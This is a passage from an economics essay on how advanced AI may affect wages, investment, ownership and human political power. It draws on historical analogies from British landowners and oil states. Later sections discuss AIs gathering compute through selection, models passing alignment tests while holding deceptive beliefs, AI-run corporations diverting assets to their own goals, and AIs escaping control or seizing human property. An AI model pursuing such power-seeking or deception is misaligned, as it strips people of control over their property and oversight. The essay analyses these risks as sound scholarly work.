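The evidence is more encouraging for care. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies in which 6,282 people received sympathetic replies about emotional events in their lives. AI wrote the replies, but people found them more supportive when they believed that a human had written them. Ratings alone would be weak evidence of demand, since readers in Abel and Johnson's study also rated the human author higher but then paid no more. However, Neuroscience News' *People Prefer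 Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing* reports that participants would wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get one from AI at once. This suggests they would give something up for human empathy, though it doesn't show how much they would pay.

*Demand for Conversational AI*, by Ash, Capozza and Galletta, surveyed 1,989 Americans about different uses of chatbots. People were most interested in practical help and least interested in romance, and making the service free raised interest in friendship and romance less than interest in practical uses. Cheap AI may therefore draw fewer customers away from people who provide company than from people who do practical tasks.

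The public also wants to keep AI out of some jobs. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a survey of 2,357 American adults by Simon Friis and James Riley. The public would let AI take over 30 percent of occupations, or 58 percent if AI clearly outperformed people at lower cost. But people rejected AI priests, childcare workers and therapists, however good they were. Such views could lead to laws that protect these jobs even if customers wouldn't pay extra for a human. Trammell expects these laws to be temporary, because societies have often changed which decisions they trust only to people.

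### Who would earn the money

A high labour share could still leave most people with very little if a few stars earned most of the wages. Suppose labour gets 60 percent of an average income of 100 per worker, so the average wage is 60. If income then grows tenfold and labour's share falls only to 50 percent, the average wage rises to 500. But if the top 1 percent of workers take 90 percent of all wages, the other 99 percent earn about 50 each, less than the original average of 60.

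Entertainment is likely to produce this pattern, because one singer can perform for a whole stadium and sell recordings to everyone else. Care would spread its income much more widely, since a nurse can look after only a few patients at a time. Collier (2026), in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, expects people to find relational work through personal connections, which would leave isolated people worse off.

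Care workers also need customers who can pay. Suppose 1 percent of people own all the machines, and each wants one person's undivided attention for all 112 of their waking hours each week. Each owner would employ fewer than three people full-time, or less than 3 percent of the population in total. The owners might also buy handmade furniture or hire orchestras, but they would have to buy a great deal to keep everyone else in work. The rest could look after one another, but that wouldn't give them any of the owners' land or machine-made goods. A government could tax the owners and hire millions of nurses and teachers, but their wages would then depend on the tax as much as on a preference for human care.

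## Whether automation can pay for itself: the breakaway model and the evidence of 2026

Workers also save part of their pay and spend the rest. Their savings help pay for data centres and robots through pension funds and bank deposits, and their spending keeps most companies in business. An economy that could produce everything without people might therefore still need their money to keep automating.

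In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) study the saving part of this problem. They ask when the income from machines becomes large enough to pay for more machines without wages contributing.

### Artificial labour and the breakaway point

The breakaway model adds a third input, artificial labour, to the usual capital and human labour. Artificial labour is machine capacity that does a worker's job but that people can build, own and multiply like capital. For example, an AI agent does the job of an insurance claims handler, but its earnings go to its owner, who can spend them on more agents.

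The automation frontier is the share of tasks that artificial labour does. Raising that share costs money, and so does replacing worn-out machines. Breakaway is the point at which saving out of machine income (the income from capital and artificial labour together) covers both costs.

Suppose the economy's output is 100, continued automation requires investment of 30, and machine owners save 40 percent of their income. If machine income is 60, the owners save 24, and workers have to supply the other 6, which is 15 percent of their income of 40. If machine income is 80, the owners save 32, and automation can continue even if workers save nothing. In this economy, breakaway comes when machine income reaches 75.

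The result depends heavily on the saving rate. Owners who saved 60 percent would reach breakaway at a machine income of only 50. If they saved 25 percent, they could never reach it, because even from an income of 100 they would save only 25.

The model classifies saving by the source of the income, regardless of who receives it. A nurse who puts part of her salary into a pension fund is saving from labour income, but when the fund reinvests dividends from its AI shares, that counts as saving from machine income, even though the money is still hers. Breakaway could therefore happen whether ownership is widespread or concentrated.

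Breakaway also has to last even though automation gets more expensive as it advances. In the simplest version of the model, the cost of automating tasks at a given pace is inversely proportional to the share of tasks that people still do. As that share falls from 50 to 20 percent, the cost rises 2.5-fold.

### Reaching breakaway while output falls

Edhan and Hellman's most surprising finding is that automation can bring breakaway closer even while it makes the economy smaller. Their production function, without a term for AI that makes workers more productive, is

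Y = K^α M^(1 − α), where M = ((1 − β)L^ρ + βΛ^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Y is output, K is capital, L is human labour and Λ (lambda) is artificial labour. β is the automation frontier, α is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital, and ρ sets how easily artificial labour replaces human labour.

If α = 1/3, ρ = 0.5 and the economy has only 0.8 units of artificial labour for every unit of human labour, automating more tasks reduces output, because it spreads scarce machines over more of the work and leaves plentiful workers with less to do. The table sets output at 100 when machines do half of all tasks. It assumes that 1 of the 30 units of investment pays for new automation and the other 29 for upkeep.

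| | 50% of tasks automated | 80% of tasks automated |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 96 |
| Labour income | 35 | 14 |
| Machine income | 65 | 82 |
| Saving from machine income | 26 | 33 |
| Investment needed | 30 | 31.5 |

Output falls by about 4 percent, but machine income rises by a quarter because owners receive a much larger share of output. Their saving now covers the investment. If new automation had cost 5 units at the start instead of 1, it would cost 12.5 at the higher level, and the economy would not have reached breakaway.

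It is less clear why firms would automate this way. Edhan and Hellman take the pace of automation as given rather than deriving it from what firms find profitable. A firm would normally leave a task to a worker who did it more cheaply. It might automate anyway if payroll taxes made workers artificially expensive, or if it expected much better machines soon. The finding therefore warns that output could shrink, but doesn't predict that it will.

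The same example shows that an economy may still need workers after it has stopped needing their savings. If everyone stopped work when machines did 80 percent of tasks, output would drop from 96 to 69. Even if machine owners received all 69, they would save only 27.5, less than the 31.5 needed, so a general strike could still halt automation. Conversely, an economy that has automated nearly everything may still need workers' savings if its machine owners save very little.

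Pay can rise or fall with breakaway. Adding artificial labour to tasks that machines already do always increases saving from machine income, but with α at 1/3 it raises total wages only if the elasticity of substitution between human and artificial labour is below 3. In the example the elasticity is 2, so workers gain when owners build more machines for automated tasks but lose when owners automate new ones.

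Edhan and Hellman also consider jobs, which bundle several tasks together. An employer keeps a person until machines can do all of the job's essential tasks. If every job has five such tasks, drawn at random, 41 percent of jobs still need a person when machines do 90 percent of tasks, and about 5 percent do when machines do 99 percent. Total wages can then shrink towards zero while income per remaining job holds steady or rises. That would help workers little if everyone still wanted to work, because more people would have to share each job.

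### When falling wages starve investment

*Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) describes an economy that could never reach breakaway. People live for two periods. When young, they do unskilled work and save half their wages, which they invest in machines and in their own skills. When old, they spend all the income from both. Nobody saves any machine income, so all investment has to come from the wages of the young.

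In the paper's example, output is 10 × N^0.6 × S^0.4, where S is the amount of skill and N is the unskilled work that young people and machines do. (The paper prints both exponents as 0.5, but its results require 0.6 and 0.4.) A machine at first does as much work as one young worker, until an unexpected improvement lets it do as much as ten.

| | Before | When machines improve | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
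| Output | 18.1 | 51.9 | 22.7 |
| Wage of the young | 5.1 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Machines | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| Skills | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.44 |

Output almost triples at first, and old people, who own the machines, do extremely well. But the wage of the young halves, so they invest half as much. The next generation starts with fewer machines and less skill, which pushes wages down further. Output falls by more than half from its peak, though it still ends up 25 percent higher than before the improvement. Every generation after the one that gained at first is worse off.

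In *Robots Are Us*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues get an even worse result from a related model, where output itself can end up lower than before. Imas reports in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* that in one of their simulations, national income rises 7.8 percent and then falls to 4.2 percent below its starting point, as the capital stock shrinks by 65 percent. That simulation sets the propensity to save at 0.2, but at 0.85 the same technology makes people permanently better off. Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, likewise find that better robots are more likely to harm young workers and later generations when the saving rate is low.

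The two groups therefore disagree mainly about what machine owners do with their money. Sachs and Kotlikoff assume that owners spend everything before they die, while Edhan and Hellman assume that they save a fixed share. Neither pair explains why owners would behave that way. Edhan and Hellman's assumption seems closer to how AI companies operate, since a company can reinvest its profits without waiting for a shareholder to save, and it doesn't retire. Sachs and Kotlikoff's result would matter more in a country where most capital funded pensions and retirees spent the proceeds.

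### Who would buy the output?

Companies also need customers. Brady (2026) describes a widely read essay, "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", in which white-collar workers lose their jobs while the owners of computing power grow very rich. The result is "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts even though demand has collapsed.

Imas illustrates the worry with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners. Everyone lives on fish and coconuts, and each owner wants only 10 of each a day. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers have no wages to spend. The machines could supply 10,000 items a day, but the owners want only 200 between them, so most of the machines stand idle.

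In a real economy, the income that workers lose goes to owners, who can spend or invest it. Companies that once sold bread to workers might close, while companies that build yachts, laboratories or power stations expand. Firms can also be one another's customers, as in the production web. Demand collapses only if owners want neither to buy more nor to invest.

Imas gives an example of how bad this could be, in which workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive and owners spend 20. Output equals the spending that doesn't depend on income, divided by the share of extra income that people don't spend. Before AGI, labour receives 60 percent of income, so people spend an average of 62 cents of each extra dollar. Spending that doesn't depend on income is 38, so output is 38/0.38 = 100. Then labour's share drops to 5 percent, and people spend an average of only 23.5 cents of each extra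 dollar. Lower prices raise the spending that doesn't depend on income to 40, but output still falls to 40/0.765, or about 52.

This calculation leaves out investment. When Imas includes it, he finds that investment would have to rise from 15 percent of output to more than 50 percent to prevent a slump. Lower interest rates normally encourage companies to borrow and build, but rates can't fall far below zero. If too few projects were worthwhile even at the lowest possible rate, output would shrink until people saved no more than companies wanted to invest.

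Imas thinks this is unlikely because labour's share would have to fall very far, the rich would have to run out of things to want, and governments would have to do nothing. He and Patel agreed in their interview that it would be strange for investors to have AGI and not want more data centres to run it. A temporary slump is more plausible, because people who lose their jobs cut their spending immediately, whereas a new power station takes years to plan and build.

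The "Ghost GDP" scenario also requires owners to spend too little, whereas Sachs and Kotlikoff's model requires them to spend so much that nothing is left to invest. An economy that reaches breakaway avoids both problems if its owners save a lot and invest the savings in machines.

Companies' need for customers therefore gives workers little protection. Even if companies as a group would benefit from better-paid customers, a single company that raised its wages by $1 million would get back only the small part its staff spent on its own products. Each company would do better to leave the raises to others.

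### What the figures for late 2026 show

Labour's share of output in American business outside farming was 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). The share was 63.9 percent in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026) and 53.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025 (Fortune, 2026). It fell by about 1.1 percentage points in the last year, almost three times the average annual pace since 2000.

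A year is a short time, however, and the bureau revises its figures. GDN Online notes that labour's share of income has been falling for decades, partly because of weaker unions and globalisation. The level also depends on the definition. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) puts employees' pay at 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, while Korinek and colleagues' scenarios start from a labour share of 60 percent. Imas told Patel about research that finds no long-run fall when the accounting rules are kept the same.

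Judging how close breakaway is requires a saving rate as well as the official figure. Some of the income that doesn't go to workers is rent on land or the profit of a family restaurant. Even if all of it were machine income, owners would receive 47.3 of every 100 units of output, and they would have to save 63 percent of that to cover the investment of 30 in the first example.

Output in the same quarter grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent with no increase in hours worked. *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026) reports that employers added only 63,000 jobs a month. American companies can evidently grow without much extra human work, but that is very different from needing no human work at all. Quarterly figures are also volatile. Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown 2.3 percent a year, barely faster than the 2.2 percent average since 1947.

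AI may be affecting young workers first. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France has declined more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that the total number of employees has not visibly fallen.

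Both findings suggest that employers can manage with fewer beginners while keeping their experienced staff. They don't prove that AI is responsible, since interest rates also rose sharply in 2022 and may have hurt some of the same industries. In Sachs and Kotlikoff's model, the decline starts when young people's pay falls, but today's 22-year-olds do little of the economy's saving, so a shortage of investment would take many years to appear, if it appeared at all.

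Machines already do much more of the work inside AI companies. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) takes its headline figure from the company's securities filing. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic also estimated in a September 2026 post that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

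The research figure is the closest thing we have to a measure of the automation frontier, though it covers only one unusual company. It rose remarkably fast in six months. If AI came to lead nearly all such work, AI progress might depend much less on how many researchers a company could hire. The code figure is weaker evidence, because an engineer who decides what to build and checks the result may be indispensable even if they write no code.

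Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). At the top of that range, each release involves more than twice as much coding as before. Downloads didn't keep pace with coding either. Something other than writing code now holds software back, such as testing, approval or a lack of customers for another app. As long as people do some of the work of producing software, companies still depend on them, however much code AI writes.

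The evidence on borrowing is the most directly relevant to breakaway. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank of England described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one place could spread. It also thought share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expect.

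So AI companies are not paying for their expansion entirely out of their own income, and some construction would stop if lenders lost confidence. But outside money isn't necessarily workers' money, and the $300 billion total doesn't show how much of it is. A bond may belong to a nurses' pension fund, in which case automation depends on savings from wages, or to a billionaire reinvesting dividends, in which case one group of machine owners is lending to another.

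Companies may also borrow because they want to build now and expect the income later. Heavy borrowing in 2026 is therefore consistent with both breakaway some years from now and a bust that leaves data centres half-empty.

### Which measures would detect breakaway

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators of whether AI is transforming the American economy. Its update of 1 July 2026 found no decisive evidence of such a transformation. Six indicators were neutral, including output growth and productivity growth. Four gave mild evidence, including real interest rates and electricity generation. The two that gave strong evidence were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in companies' fixed assets.

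The researchers judge whether evidence is "strong" by comparing recent values with what they would expect if each trend had levelled off in 2010, so an indicator that has simply kept rising since long before modern AI can count as strong evidence. Both of these indicators have been rising for that long.

The share of electronics spending that goes to owners of capital, added up across the whole supply chain, is an especially useful neutral indicator of whether production still needs people. It would be 100 percent if machines could make electronics from the mine to the finished chip with no human work. Trammell told Patel that it has been stable at around 50 percent, and Stanford's data show it flat or slightly falling, so machines are still a long way from reproducing themselves without paid human help.

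None of the 12 indicators measures breakaway, because none distinguishes saving out of wages from saving out of machine income. A better measure would add the profits that companies reinvest to the investment income that households save, then compare the total with the cost of replacing old machines and automating new tasks. Statisticians would need to know who ultimately holds AI companies' bonds and shares, and whether the money used to buy them came from wages. They would also have to separate spending on automation from other investment, since new office computers could replace staff or give them better tools.

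A fall in the use of workers' savings would not be enough to show that automation can pay for itself. Edhan and Hellman show that investors who expect wages to shrink may start to reduce their use of this money while it is still worth having, because changing their sources of finance quickly is expensive. They could do so well before machine income could cover the full cost of automation. More convincing evidence would be several years in which total wages fell and people saved less from them, while investment in automation kept growing out of reinvested profits.

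## Landowners in the Industrial Revolution: whether ownership keeps people in control

If machines earn enough to pay for more machines, the people who own them can stop working. Many people find this reassuring. In their view, everyone would become a rentier, a person who lives on income from property, in this case the machines. Some would own far more than others, but humans as a group would stay in charge because they would own everything.

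The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024) doubts that owning capital will keep people in control, because of what happened to Europe's landed aristocrats. They entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the government. Over the next 100 to 200 years they became minor players at best, in many countries without any violence. Millidge thinks the same could happen to humanity in a peaceful slow takeoff, even if people start out owning all the capital and everyone respects the law.

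### Why owners fall behind

An economic revolution changes which kinds of capital matter. According to the economist John Kay, farm estates were the main component of capital two centuries ago. The growth of the Industrial Revolution came from factories, canals and railways, so a family that owned only wheat fields missed most of it. In an AI economy, the best returns may come from computing power, AI systems or something nobody has invented yet. People whose wealth is in houses and shops could miss those returns.

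Millidge thinks it is much harder than it sounds for owners to protect themselves by buying a small piece of every business, which is roughly what index funds do. Index funds buy established companies, but in an industrial revolution most of the growth comes from new ones, which often don't need outside money. Many industrialists borrowed enough to buy one factory or mine and then expanded using their profits, so an aristocrat who wanted to invest with them had little to buy.

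Newcomers also keep part of the value they create, which Millidge calls leakage. Suppose a field yields £100 a year more than a tenant family needs to live on. The landlord knows this from long experience and can charge nearly £100, so the tenant never saves enough to become independent. A mill on the same field would earn £1,000, but the landlord knows only farming and has to compete with other landlords. If he charges £150, the mill owner keeps £850 a year and can soon buy land of his own. Human investors would face the same problem with independent AI agents. To capture all the value, they would have to charge each agent the most it could afford, in industries they barely understood.

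Even people who keep their shares may lose control of the companies they own. Managers know far more about a business than its investors do, and someone with money in thousands of companies has little reason to study any of them. Diversifying therefore protects an owner's wealth but weakens their control. AI managers would widen this gap in knowledge, and Millidge thinks people might lose practical control well before they lost ownership, much as the boards do in Critch's production web.

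Millidge doesn't expect people to become poor. He notes that a modestly rich person today, with modern medicine and easy travel, probably lives better than a powerful lord did several centuries ago. He also expects the change to take many decades or even centuries, and human political power to outlast economic power. He therefore mainly predicts relative disempowerment, though he thinks people's long-run survival would depend on how fiercely AIs competed for the resources people need.

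### How fast a small leak adds up

Millidge argues that the original owners' share of a growing economy must shrink unless they capture all the new value. If 1 percent of their wealth goes to newcomers in each round of growth, their share after n rounds is 0.99^n, which falls to half after 69 rounds and to a tenth after about 229. He thinks newcomers actually capture more than half of the value in each round. If the owners lost half of their wealth each time, they would have less than 1 percent of the economy after seven rounds.

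A round has no fixed length, but Millidge expects rounds to get shorter as growth speeds up. The original owners could lose half their share after 69 rounds. That would take more than 1,700 years if each round lasted 25 years, but could happen within a lifetime if each lasted one year.

The calculation also assumes that owners lose part of their total wealth. If newcomers take only part of the gains on that wealth, the owners' share falls much more slowly. Suppose the whole economy grows by a factor of G, a fraction l of the owners' gains goes steadily to newcomers, and newcomers earn the same rate of return but keep all of it. The owners' share then falls to G^(−l) of its starting value. After the economy has grown a hundredfold, owners who lose 1 percent of their gains still have about 95 percent of their original share, while those who lose half have only 10 percent. If the losses come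 out of gains, Millidge's conclusion therefore depends on those losses being large.

Wealth can also flow back, for instance if a government taxes the newcomers and pays the money to the original owners. Let s be the original owners' share. In each round they lose ls and receive t(1 − s), where l is now the fraction of their whole wealth that leaks and t is the fraction of the newcomers' wealth that returns. The share stops changing when the two amounts are equal, which happens at

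s = t/(t + l).

| Leaks each round | Returns each round | Owners' final share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | nothing | 0% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 1% | 4% | 80% |
| 50% | 1% | 2% |

Even a tiny return flow stops the share from falling to zero. If only 0.01 percent comes back, the owners end up with about 1 percent of the economy. If the economy grew to 1,000 times its current size, that share would be ten times as large as today's whole economy. People could live very well on it, though they would have little influence over the other 99 percent. Keeping half of the economy is much harder, because the return flow has to match the leak, and somebody must have the power to make the newcomers pay.

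### What happened to Britain's landowners

British landowners lasted longer than Millidge's summary suggests. According to The New York Review of Books, about 7,500 families still owned four fifths of the land in the British Isles in the 1870s, about a century after Britain's first factories opened. A history textbook from Macmillan says that landowners dominated Parliament for most of the nineteenth century, although, like Millidge, it attributes their eventual decline to industry.

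Historians have usually dated landowners' financial collapse to the decades after 1875. The London Review of Books' review of David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* describes the sudden ruin of many landed families, especially the less wealthy, between 1875 and 1925. Huge imports from North and South America pushed down the price of grain and meat, and taxes rose steeply. Industry contributed indirectly, since railways and steamships made American wheat cheap to bring to Britain.

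In *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, Bond and Morton tested this account with probate records, which give the value of what people leave when they die. They found values for 3,074 of the 4,014 hereditary peers who died in that period. Farmland prices fell by almost two thirds in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, but the peers' average wealth, adjusted for inflation, rose and kept pace with national income per person. It began to decline only among peers who inherited their titles after the First World War. Even then, the typical peer left more than £1 million in 2018 money.

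The timing suggests that taxes did more damage than factories. The top rate of inheritance tax rose from 20 to 40 percent in 1920 and later reached 80 percent. Industrialists' share of the country's wealth also shrank. The richest 1 percent of Britons owned about 70 percent of the wealth at the end of the nineteenth century and less than 20 percent by the early 1980s, and the peers' fortunes fell along with everyone else's in that group. If competition from new industries had been the main cause, the industrialists should have gained while the peers lost.

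But probate records have serious gaps. The figures leave out trusts and most family land, so some of the apparent decline may be tax avoidance. They also begin in 1858, too late to show what landowners lost earlier in the Industrial Revolution. The average includes businessmen who had recently become peers. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) found that these newcomers were much richer than the old landed peers and hid a decline between the wars, so the old families probably did worse than the average suggests.

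Many families did move their money. Rothery, in *The wealth of the English landed gentry, 1870–1935*, studied 250 landowners below the rank of peer, from 124 families in three counties. On average they left about £78,000 in personal wealth, and the level held up through the farming slump because many had invested outside agriculture. The richest, John Michael Williams, left £1.6 million in 1880. His family had made its money in mining before it bought land, and he owned shares in Cornish and New York railways. Others failed completely, and one left £5.

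Rothery's figures can't show how many families succeeded overall, because his sample over-represents the wealthier gentry and mostly leaves out land held in family settlements, the legal arrangements that kept estates together. For twelve landowners who died after 1926, the records cover wealth both inside and outside settlements, and 82 percent of the total was still inside them.

The Strode family of Devon shows how a landowning family could sell land and invest elsewhere. In the summer of 1919 they auctioned farms with a combined reserve price of £43,095, mostly to the tenants who worked them. Six months later, George Strode told his broker to put £22,000 into eleven investments. He chose £15,000 of Australian state bonds paying 3.5 to 5 percent and smaller stakes in companies such as the Melbourne electricity supply and an Argentine railway. When his broker suggested rubber shares, he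 objected that they were speculative.

Strode could invest across the world with a few letters, so exchanging one form of capital for another was easier than Millidge implies. But he chose safety over growth. A family that lived on the interest from such bonds would still have £22,000 decades later, but that would be a much smaller share of an economy that had grown many times over.

### Landowners lost their political power first

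In 1867, Parliament gave the vote to many unskilled workers in towns, and in 1884 it extended the vote further. Landowners still controlled the House of Lords, which could block any law. *United Kingdom*, an article by campaigners for land taxes, describes how the Lords lost their veto over money bills. In 1909 the government proposed new taxes on land, and the Lords rejected the budget. After two general elections in 1910, the Parliament Act of 1911 permanently removed the veto.

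Landowners therefore lost the power to block taxes about a decade before their wealth began to fall. Some sold land because they feared what the government would do next. Historians generally accept that about 6 million acres changed hands between 1910 and 1921, though some dispute the figure. Most of the gentry's land went to the tenants, so much of what the landowners gave up went to ordinary farmers rather than to the new industrial class.

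This history supports Millidge's conclusion better than his explanation. Owning most of the country's land didn't keep the aristocrats in control, but there is little sign that newcomers simply outgrew them, at least after 1858. Voters and tax collectors seem to have mattered more. Governments needed voters as workers and soldiers, and one explanation for the high taxes after the First World War is that the rich had to compensate everyone else for their sacrifices during the war.

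The parallel with AI is weaker for the same reason. If humanity were the new aristocracy, AIs would need some equivalent of the vote before they could tax humans. If firms and armies no longer needed most people, those people would find it harder to tax the few who owned the machines. The pressure that brought down the landowners could then disappear, making the new owners more secure than the landowners were.

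### Could AIs own what leaks?

The mill owners who overtook the aristocrats were human, as were the tenants who bought their farms, so humanity as a whole lost nothing when the aristocrats lost their position. People as a group would lose out only if AIs came to hold the wealth that today's owners lose. At present, an AI can't legally own anything, and whatever it earns belongs to the person or company that runs it.

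*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes that the law recognise algorithmic corporations, or A-corps, which AIs would run but people would own. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The purpose is to make AIs accountable. AI agents can copy themselves, merge and vanish, so it is hard for a court to know which one caused some harm. The court could fine the A-corp instead, and the AIs running it would have a reason to obey the law because they need its money and compute to achieve their goals.

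Control would work through a secret digital key. The owner would give the key to an AI manager, and the law would treat any action signed with it as the A-corp's own. The manager could give other AIs narrower permissions, such as spending up to $100 or reading the accounts without changing them. A public register would show who owned each A-corp. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require AIs to register before they do business with the public.

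On paper, people would keep control of all the assets, because every A-corp would have a human owner who could take the profits or close it. But some of that control might pass to the AIs. Arbel and colleagues suggest that an owner might let successful AI managers spend part of the assets on their own goals, as a kind of salary. Suppose every owner gave the AIs 1 percent of the remaining assets each year, and the AIs saved everything they received and earned the same return as the owners. After 69 years, half of the assets would serve the AIs' goals, though the register would still list people as the owners of all of them.

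Arbel and colleagues reply to the worry about gradual disempowerment that, without A-corps, the profits from automation may go to the few companies that develop AI. Governments could tax A-corps and pay the money to people who had lost their jobs. Voters could also keep A-corps out of critical industries, or let them grow only if they had a good record. In the dilution formula, the taxes would raise t and the limits would lower l. Both measures depend on voters keeping their power over the economy, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they will.

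### Selection among AIs that copy themselves

An AI that does exactly what its owner wants has no need for wealth of its own. Leakage becomes dangerous if AIs start to pursue their own survival and growth, and Millidge argued in 2023 that selection could lead even initially aligned AIs to do this. Evolution requires only that things copy themselves, that the copies vary, and that some variants spread faster than others. People can copy an AI cheaply, and further training or different instructions can change how each copy behaves.

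Suppose one AI in a million has a slight tendency to gather computing power for itself, and this lets its type multiply 10 percent faster than the others in each round of copying. After 145 rounds, its type would make up half the population. This could happen without anyone designing an AI to seek power, but only if people overlooked the problem for a long time.

*Darwin's LLMs* argues that natural selection is already shaping AI models. So far, however, people do most of the selecting. Companies keep the models that customers like and retire the rest, much as farmers breed from their calmest animals, and this can make AI more obedient. The danger is that people select for what they can see. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) studied how repeated testing can spread deceptive beliefs through a population of models. Each belief in the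 simulation had a score for how well it did on an alignment test and a separate value for its real effect. A simulation can't show how often this happens in real AI systems, but it shows why passing a test every year may not keep a population safe.

Arbel and colleagues also rely on selection, and expect it to help. If an A-corp's AIs waste its money or fight over it, the A-corp runs out of compute and fails. The survivors would be good at holding on to resources and pursuing shared goals, so they would predict and avoid legal penalties. But those goals need not be the owner's. An A-corp could survive for decades by obeying the law and paying reasonable dividends while putting everything else into its own expansion.

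Millidge proposes preventing AI populations that can copy themselves, do business and cover their own costs. He would still allow AI that automates an office process or organises an event, because these systems do short tasks for a person. Regulators could also require a human to approve or audit an AI's decisions. He thinks little would be lost, since companies have more use for an AI that obeys them than for an independent one. He also points out that regulation has held back whole fields before, including nuclear power and genetic engineering.

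This conflicts with the A-corp proposal, which would give AIs a legal way to trade and buy their own compute. Arbel and colleagues would answer that AIs without a legal way to gather resources would look for hidden ways to do so. That is a good argument for a register, but a register doesn't require letting AIs spend the assets on their own goals. A government could adopt the register and the fines, prohibit the salaries, and limit how long an A-corp operates without human approval.

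Either approach would face the competitive pressure that drives the production web, and Millidge lists the slow growth of autonomy as one way independent AIs might emerge. He thinks some AIs will eventually escape human control whatever governments do. He intends his remedy to gain time until people can defend themselves with the help of aligned AIs and perhaps one day merge with machines.

### Would property rights survive?

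The argument so far has assumed that everyone respects property. Zvi Mowshowitz rejects this assumption in *Dos Capital*, a post responding to Trammell and Patel's essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*. He criticises the essay for taking for granted that people will go on owning most capital and that nobody will seize it. He quotes Yudkowsky, who compares this assumption to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea.

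Mowshowitz thinks people would lose even if AIs never stole anything. The best investor would be an AI told to earn the highest return, so AIs that could own capital would end up with all of it. If the law barred them from owning anything, he thinks they would struggle to trade and the property system might stop working. That second claim is less convincing, because employees buy and sell for companies every day without owning the goods.

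The best reason to expect property rights to last is that AIs might need them too. Mowshowitz mentions a proposal by Guive Assadi to let AIs own property so that they have a stake in the legal system. Arbel and colleagues similarly argue that if many A-corps profit from trade and enforceable contracts, they have a reason to act together against any AI that threatens the system. An AI might also have a reason not to help seize people's houses, since its own assets could be seized later.

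Mowshowitz replies that AIs could agree to take human property while respecting each other's. He says groups with great wealth but little power have often had their property taken this way. Britain's inheritance tax shows that a legal system can target some owners and spare others. By 1941 the top rate was 65 percent, but that rate applied only to estates worth more than £2 million. The government could take most of a duke's fortune without making a shopkeeper fear for his savings. Similarly, a law that took property only from humans need not make AIs fear for their own.

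More reassuringly, most of the peers stayed rich after they lost their veto, despite decades of heavy taxes, because the state kept enforcing their remaining rights. Mowshowitz himself thinks a very small tax on a vastly richer economy could support everyone alive in great comfort, if people could still enforce it.

People's ability to enforce their property rights depends on who controls the courts, the police and the army. In the early years of a slow takeoff, people would still do most of this work, and an AI that ignored a court order would lose access to its bank account and its data centre. If machines later took over policing and defence, property rights would depend on whether those machines enforced court rulings against AIs. Aligned machines would, but machines that served only themselves would have no reason to, and a title deed would then not protect people.

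## Oil states: whether governments neglect citizens they do not need

Police and courts protect people's property only as long as the government wants them to. Governments have had practical reasons to protect it, because they needed citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices. Governments with a lot of oil money need their citizens less, so their record helps show how states treat people they could partly do without.

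### Why rulers share power

Charles Tilly, a historian and sociologist, traced the growth of European states to war. Kings needed money and soldiers from their subjects to fight one another. Taking both by force was hard because merchants hid their silver and conscripts deserted, so kings often bargained. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) cites Tilly among the scholars who think people began to demand representation when rulers tried to raise taxes.

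Weapons also affected how many people a ruler had to please. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) give an example from the ancient world. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron later let rulers arm much of the population, after which power spread more widely and economic inequality fell.

Kulveit and colleagues call the protection people get from being needed "implicit alignment", and they apply the idea to states as well. They think states offer public schools and broad political participation partly because they need their citizens' work, taxes and military service.

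### The intelligence curse

A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource rather than from taxing its people's work. Drago and Laine expect AI to push ordinary countries towards this condition, which they call the intelligence curse. In their view, governments and companies look after people both because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and because they can threaten those in power, through votes or revolts.

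A government that builds a school today can collect more tax in twenty years, when its pupils earn higher wages. If AI companies provide most of its revenue, the school costs money without bringing in much more tax. Drago and Laine use this argument against the hope that demand for human teachers will keep teachers employed. Parents may well want a human teacher, but somebody still has to pay for the school. A government could tax AI companies to support everyone, but it might then fall behind rival countries that let their companies reinvest the money.

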